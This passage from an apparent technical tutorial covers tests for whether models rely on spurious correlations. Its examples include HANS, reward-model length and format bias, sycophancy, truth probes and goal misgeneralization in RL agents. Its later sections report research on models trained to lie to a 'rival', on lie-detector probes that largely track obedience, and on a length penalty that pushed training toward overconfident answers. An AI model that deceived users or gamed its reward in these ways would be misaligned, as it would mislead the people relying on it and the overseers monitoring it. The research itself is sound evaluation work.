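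Edits can change more than the attribute being tested. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several cues occurred together, the editor removed them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of each one. For images, pasting each bird onto another background of the same type shows how much of the effect comes from editing alone.

Suppressors need particular care because editing x₂ alone changes the output of the model that computes x₁ − x₂. A change in the disturbance would shift x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leave the output unchanged. Replacing a photograph's background without changing the light on the bird is like editing x₂ alone.

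### Testing independence given the label

If editing isn't possible, a tester can check whether predictions depend on the attribute among inputs with the same label. The table shows how often two classifiers predict "waterbird" in the 90/10 bird data. One uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on either background, and the other relies on the background.

| Images | Bird-based classifier | Background-based classifier |
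|---|---|---|
| All images over water | 82% | 100% |
| All images over land | 18% | 0% |
| Waterbirds over water | 90% | 100% |
| Waterbirds over land | 90% | 0% |
| Landbirds over water | 10% | 100% |
| Landbirds over land | 10% | 0% |

Across all images, the bird-based classifier's predictions correlate strongly with the background because most birds over water are waterbirds. This correlation disappears within each type of bird. The background-based classifier fails the test because its predictions still correlate with the background within both types.

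The right test depends on the direction of causation between the input and the label. Veitch and colleagues show that if the label causes the input, as when a critic's verdict shapes the text of a review, predictions should be independent of the attribute given the label. When a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a review will get, the input influences the label instead. If the type of product affects both the votes and how positive reviews are, the predictions of a model that ignores positivity should be independent of it overall, but they may still depend on it among reviews with the same number of votes.

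Passing the test is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. If moving birds to water raises the scores of half of them and lowers the scores of the other half, the overall distribution of scores may not change. Failing the test doesn't prove that the model relies on a spurious correlation, because waterbirds over land may be harder to see, or more of them may belong to a species that is hard to recognise.

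With continuous features, the tester can't compare cells. In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues ran three statistical tests with a significance threshold of 0.01 and took the majority result, because no single test controls false alarms for every continuous distribution. One of the tests shuffles the features and predictions 1,000 times within each label to estimate how much dependence chance would produce. The method can show that predictions share information with a feature, but it can't show that changing the feature would change the predictions. When they applied it to skin lesion classifiers, they found that a network trained from scratch used different features from one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

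A suppressor can pass this test, which a shortcut would normally fail. In Wilming and colleagues' example, the output x₁ − x₂ always equals the label, so x₂ is independent of the output given the label.

Another check is possible when data come from several environments. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) measures how much a model's average output shifts in each environment when a feature is perturbed, then computes the squared ratio of the standard deviation of these shifts to their mean. For linear models under the paper's assumptions, this ratio is zero for causal features and positive for spurious ones. The check works because the distributions of the spurious features differ between environments. If only their link with the label changed, as in a decorrelated test, the ratio would also be zero for a linear model's spurious features.

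### Retraining without the attribute

Retraining can measure how much the model gained from using the attribute. The tester removes the attribute from the input, or breaks its link with the label in the training data, and compares the new model with the original on both test sets. In the example with two noisy signals, a model that estimates s₁ without x₂ explains 90.9% of the variance on either set. This is 1 point less than the original model on standard data and 3.3 points more on decorrelated data. The drop on standard data shows that x₂ added information about s₁ there.

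Ravuru and Srivastava's results for BERT are close to that second case. They retrained it alongside a small model that received only the cues, so BERT had less to gain from learning them. Accuracy on HANS, where the shared-words cue often fails, rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. Accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points, so BERT had gained little from the cues on standard data. RoBERTa, which used fewer of the cues, gained only 4.1 points on HANS.

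Removing an attribute completely can be difficult. Cropping out the background may leave its reflected light on the bird, and no crop removes a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. The tester can train a classifier to predict the attribute from the edited inputs, and accuracy above chance means traces remain. Cropping an image or removing the colour from digit images can also make the task easier. Training on data in which attribute and label are independent avoids both problems.

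### From results to likely causes

The table combines these tests. It includes missed interactions, which can cause a gap without any spurious feature.

| Results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Editing the attribute changes predictions. Retraining without it raises the decorrelated score and leaves the standard score about the same. | A shortcut that the model didn't need |
| Editing the attribute changes predictions. Retraining without it raises the decorrelated score but lowers the standard score. | A correlation that made up for noisy or missing evidence |
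| Shuffling a feature lowers the score, but the feature is unrelated to the label and predictions are independent of it given the label. | A suppressor variable |
| A model trained on decorrelated data has about the same gap. | Conflicting inputs that are harder to classify |
| The score falls when the attribute's frequency or range changes, even if attribute and label are independent in both training and test data. | Feature contamination, or too little training on the values that became common |
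| Editing a feature changes the correct answer but not the prediction. | A missed interaction |
| There is no gap, but editing the attribute changes predictions. | Effects that cancel, a weak training correlation or errors in the attribute labels |
| There is no gap, editing has no effect and predictions are independent of the attribute given the label. | Little or no reliance on this attribute, though the model may rely on others |

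## Applying the test to language models, reward models and agents

Testers of image classifiers can often count how many training images contain two given features together. This is rarely possible for a large language model, because developers seldom publish the training text, and when they do, it is too large and varied to describe. The tester therefore has to guess which features were correlated and how strongly.

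Features of text are also hard to set independently. A tester can paste any bird onto any background, but adding praise to an answer also makes it longer. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in Google's Gemini models, length and sycophancy score had a rank correlation of 0.18 across 1,200 responses. The correlation was 0.55 among responses to pressure from authority and −0.16 among responses to users who wanted praise. The data can't show whether the judges favoured long answers or long answers contained more flattery. The paper recommends a study that holds length fixed by construction.

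### Shared words and entailment

HANS tests whether a model judges that a premise implies a hypothesis merely because the two sentences share words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) built it by writing 30 templates and generating 1,000 sentence pairs from each. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise implies the hypothesis in just half the pairs. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced".

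Every pair in HANS has complete overlap, which is rare in the MNLI training data. Of the 392,702 MNLI pairs, 2,158 have complete overlap and are entailed, and 261 have complete overlap and are not, which together make up 0.6% of the data. About a third of all MNLI pairs are entailed. Labelling every complete-overlap pair "entailed" would therefore cause errors on 0.07% of a standard test set, and on 0.4% of a test set with the same marginals but no correlation between overlap and label. That gap of about a third of a percentage point would be too small to notice. HANS makes the shortcut visible by using different marginals from MNLI, with complete overlap in every pair.

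McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all four labelled almost every HANS pair "entailed". They were nearly perfect on the entailed half and mostly below 10% on the rest. Online workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so shared words did not explain the workers' errors. The researchers then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS. Most did very well on HANS afterwards, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84%. These retrained networks serve as reference models, although they may partly have memorised the templates. When the researchers withheld entailed passive sentences from the extra examples, BERT got none of them right.

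Later results for BERT are similar. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, BERT scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and one of their retrained versions averaged 54.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. Large language models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without giving it any examples, and also tried adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt.

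| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-4o with meaning graphs | 75% | 87% |

The last row shows that a HANS score can improve simply because a model answers "not entailed" more often. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, so GPT-4o gave that answer more. This raised its score on HANS, where shared words can lead a model to wrongly answer "entailed", but lowered its score on MNLI. HANS has also been public since 2019, so a recent model may have seen it in training.

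Another approach is to remove evidence from the input and measure the remaining accuracy. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs. Mistral Large 3 kept 36% of its above-chance performance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and GPT-4o 56%, compared with 72% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The remaining performance could come from a shortcut, from memory of the test or from the words that were left, which may be valid evidence. Deletion also changed how the models answered. GPT-4o's most frequent answer accounted for 38% of items with nouns and 65% without them, and correcting for this change reduced its accuracy drop from 28.2 points to 20.9.

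Some recent tests do cross the two features. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) sorts arguments by whether they are formally valid and whether people find them acceptable in everyday life. Models matched the expected answers much less often when validity and acceptability disagreed, and the drop was substantial for models trained to reason at length. Neither feature is spurious in itself, because validity matters for checking a proof and acceptability may matter for planning a conversation.

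### Guessing the training correlation

Fine-tuning a model on constructed data lets researchers choose the correlations in that data instead of guessing them. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, its own grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on these sentences, then tested them on facts of one kind written in the pattern of another.

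| Model size | Usual pattern | Another kind's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern had little effect, and accuracy stayed at 90% or more. But in training, no fact appeared in the pattern used for another kind of fact, so the overlap condition fails and some of the drop may come from unfamiliar combinations of fact and pattern.

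For models they had not trained, Shaib and colleagues inferred the correlation between templates and domains from the models' correct answers. If a model answered a question correctly in one template, they counted that template as belonging to the question's domain, and they counted templates where it failed as outside that domain. They then reworded the templates with synonyms and compared the model's accuracy on the two groups. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% on templates within the domain to 48% on those outside it, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%.

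This way of sorting would produce a drop even without a link between templates and subjects. Suppose a model's mistakes depend on quirks of particular wordings. A reworded template shares many of those quirks, so the model will do better on rewordings of prompts it has already answered correctly. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that GPT-4o was trained on the data in question. They know that OLMo-2 was, but the sorting problem also applies to it.

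Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples. Each had inputs y − 2 and y + 2 and the answer y, so the model could get the answer by adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second. Given 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On inputs like these, where the rules disagree, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Both rules fit every training example, so the training data give no basis for calling either answer wrong.

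Their medical task is closer to ordinary use. The model chose among five diagnoses, and some case descriptions included an early suggestion that added no clinical evidence. In training, the suggestion was right in 70% of the cases that had one. In the test it was always wrong, and accuracy fell from 65.8% without a suggestion to 37.0% with one. In a decorrelated test, the suggestion would be chosen at random and be right a fifth of the time, so the drop would probably be smaller. Training the model with an instruction to treat suggestions as hypotheses, while penalising it for fitting the answers under the opposite instruction, raised accuracy to 68.2% without a suggestion and 45.2% with one.

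### Length, format and agreement in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or neatly formatted text, the language model learns to produce such text. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this bias with 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other Markdown formatting. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, so style and correctness are independent.

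The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer the higher score.

| Style of the correct answer | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| More elaborate than the incorrect one | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| The same | 74.7% | 67.6% |
| Plainer | 46.6% | 69.4% |
| All nine pairings | 70.1% | 64.8% |

Skywork had the best average score among nearly 40 models, but it did worse than guessing when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. SOLAR instead favoured plain answers.

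To calculate a gap from these figures, the tester has to guess how often the correct answer was the more elaborate one in training. If it was more elaborate in 60% of pairs and plainer in 20%, a decorrelated set would have 40% of each, and Skywork's gap would be 8.5 points. If the shares were 80% and 10%, the gap would be almost 15 points. The tester can avoid this guess by reporting the three rows separately.

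The styles also differ somewhat in content. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to strip the formatting and then to summarise the plain text. In the chat prompts, this shortened correct answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which must have removed information as well as padding. Incorrect detailed answers to the same prompts averaged 406 tokens, so the wrong answer had a small advantage in length even in a "same style" comparison. In mathematics and code, the lengths were nearly equal, but Skywork's accuracy was only 28.4% and 30.7% when the correct answer had the plainer style, so unequal length can't be the main reason for its low accuracy there.

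Newer reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. On RewardBench 2, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.37 for three models with 8 billion parameters. A correction meant to remove length bias raised the highest of these to 0.44. Such correlations alone don't establish a bias, because better answers may be longer, a point *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes about its own method. People often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for long ones, so a correlation of zero may be the wrong target.

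Tests also need to separate agreement with the user from correctness. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) deliberately linked the phrase "Yes, you are right." with correct answers in the training data, then measured how often the resulting language models used it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests the reward model directly by adding an agreeing prefix to preferred and rejected answers with a probability of 30%. If both answers in a pair get the prefix together, a reward model that adds a fixed bonus for agreement will rank them as before, and the test will detect only interactions between the prefix and the rest of the answer. If the prefix is assigned to each answer independently, 42% of pairs would have it on only one answer, which would reveal the bonus.

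A reward model can pass all these tests and still cause problems in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and a length penalty. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty had shifted optimization from length to a confident tone, which the reward model also scored highly.

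Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training leads the language model to write answers that the fixed set may not represent. They propose using the corrected reward model to train the language model or select its answers, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

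### Probes for truth

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. Researchers hope that probes for truthfulness will detect when a language model is lying, but in ordinary text true statements also differ from false ones in style, topic and frequency. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) avoids these other differences by training small models on synthetic data in which every subject has one correct attribute and the only falsehoods are random errors.

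Tests for existing language models have to be built around those models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, only the characters gave false answers, so the instructions alone revealed which answers were false. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer to each question under the character's instructions. This removed one dependence but created others, because under those instructions the true answer is less likely than the false one and disobeys the request to play the character.

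Three further sets reverse one suspected correlation each:

- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Character's belief:** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express it.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

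The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Each row is a probe, described by its training data. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

| Probe's training data | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
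| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that four of the five probes largely tracked obedience, although all five appear to work in the first column. The fifth, the researchers' own, was trained partly on questions where the instructions call for the wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the three special sets are unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence, because its training data had no role-play. The list of three suspects is probably incomplete, because with Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special sets but scored 0.171 on role-play under the same instructions.

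A model can still encode the truth when a probe for it scores near zero. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either. With a rival they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for truth and for the required answer must add up to 1. For Gemma-2-9B, the ally-fitted probe's AUC for truth in rival conversations was 0.006. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same internal activity.

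The second set of probes had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't measure how much separating the two labels helped. It does show that a linear probe could still recover the bit. But the prompt contained the bit, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of it.

Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe for every new prompt can create apparent differences between prompts. On one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 with rivals, while a probe fitted on another version had an AUC of 0.986. Both were perfectly accurate with allies. Across 14 versions, the AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the fixed one.

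Wording seems to matter less than some of these other features. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes on medical questions mostly kept working when the style of language changed, but failed on negated statements and on a different collection of questions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) added statements that are neither true nor false. Probes built to classify statements as true or false often put these in one category or the other with high confidence, which suggests that the probes were partly detecting something other than truth.

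### Agents and the moved coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly in the test, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

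The score alone can't show whether an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

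An agent can also fail because it dies or gets stuck in an unfamiliar level. Langosco and colleagues counted such failures separately from runs that reached the end without the coin. To find out what the agent was aiming for, they made the end wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the network's actions and its reward estimates relied on different substitutes for the coin.

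The original training levels violate the overlap condition because the coin was always at the end. Placing it at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position evenly across the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

That does not hold in every game. In a maze where the target was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within increasingly large regions. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, was tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

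One experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" changes the ratio of keys to chests between training and testing. Agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, even though half were useless. Collecting every key had been a sensible policy in training, when chests were plentiful.

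### Audits that vary personal attributes

The same design can measure discrimination. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) used a language model to help write prompts for 70 kinds of decision, then varied the gender, race and age of the person concerned. Without further instructions, Claude 2.0 was in some settings more likely to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to favour older people. Telling it that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think first about how to avoid discrimination, substantially reduced these differences. The audit compares decisions across otherwise similar profiles, so it can be run without labels for the correct decisions.

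Its results can still depend on which profiles the auditor chooses. de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, make this argument about experiments in which people judge profiles with randomised characteristics, such as political candidates of varying gender, party and policy. Researchers usually report the average effect of changing one attribute. With f for the decision, a and a′ for two values of that attribute and b for all the others, this is

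Σ p(b) × [f(a′, b) − f(a, b)]

If the attribute doesn't interact with the others, the bracket is the same for every b, and the distribution p(b) makes no difference. If it does interact, the distribution can matter a lot. Suppose a model is 12 percentage points less likely to approve a loan for an older applicant with no savings than for a younger one with no savings, but treats older and younger applicants with savings alike. If half the profiles have no savings, the average effect of age is 6 points. If only a tenth have none, as might be true of real applicants, it is 1.2 points.

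Most such experiments give every value of an attribute equal weight, as de la Cuesta and colleagues point out. Keeping the real marginals, as a decorrelated test does, would solve the problem in the loan example but not in general. Suppose the 12-point penalty applies only to older applicants with neither savings nor a job, and that 20% of real applicants have no savings and 20% have no job. In independent profiles, 4% lack both, so the average effect is about 0.5 points. But if 15% of real applicants lack both, the average effect on real applicants is 1.8 points. Independent profiles may also include implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' work experience.

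An auditor who wants to know whether the model ever treats applicants differently because of their age can use profiles whose attributes vary independently and report the effect of age for each combination of the other attributes. To estimate how much applicants at a particular bank would be affected, the auditor needs the joint distribution of attributes among that bank's applicants.
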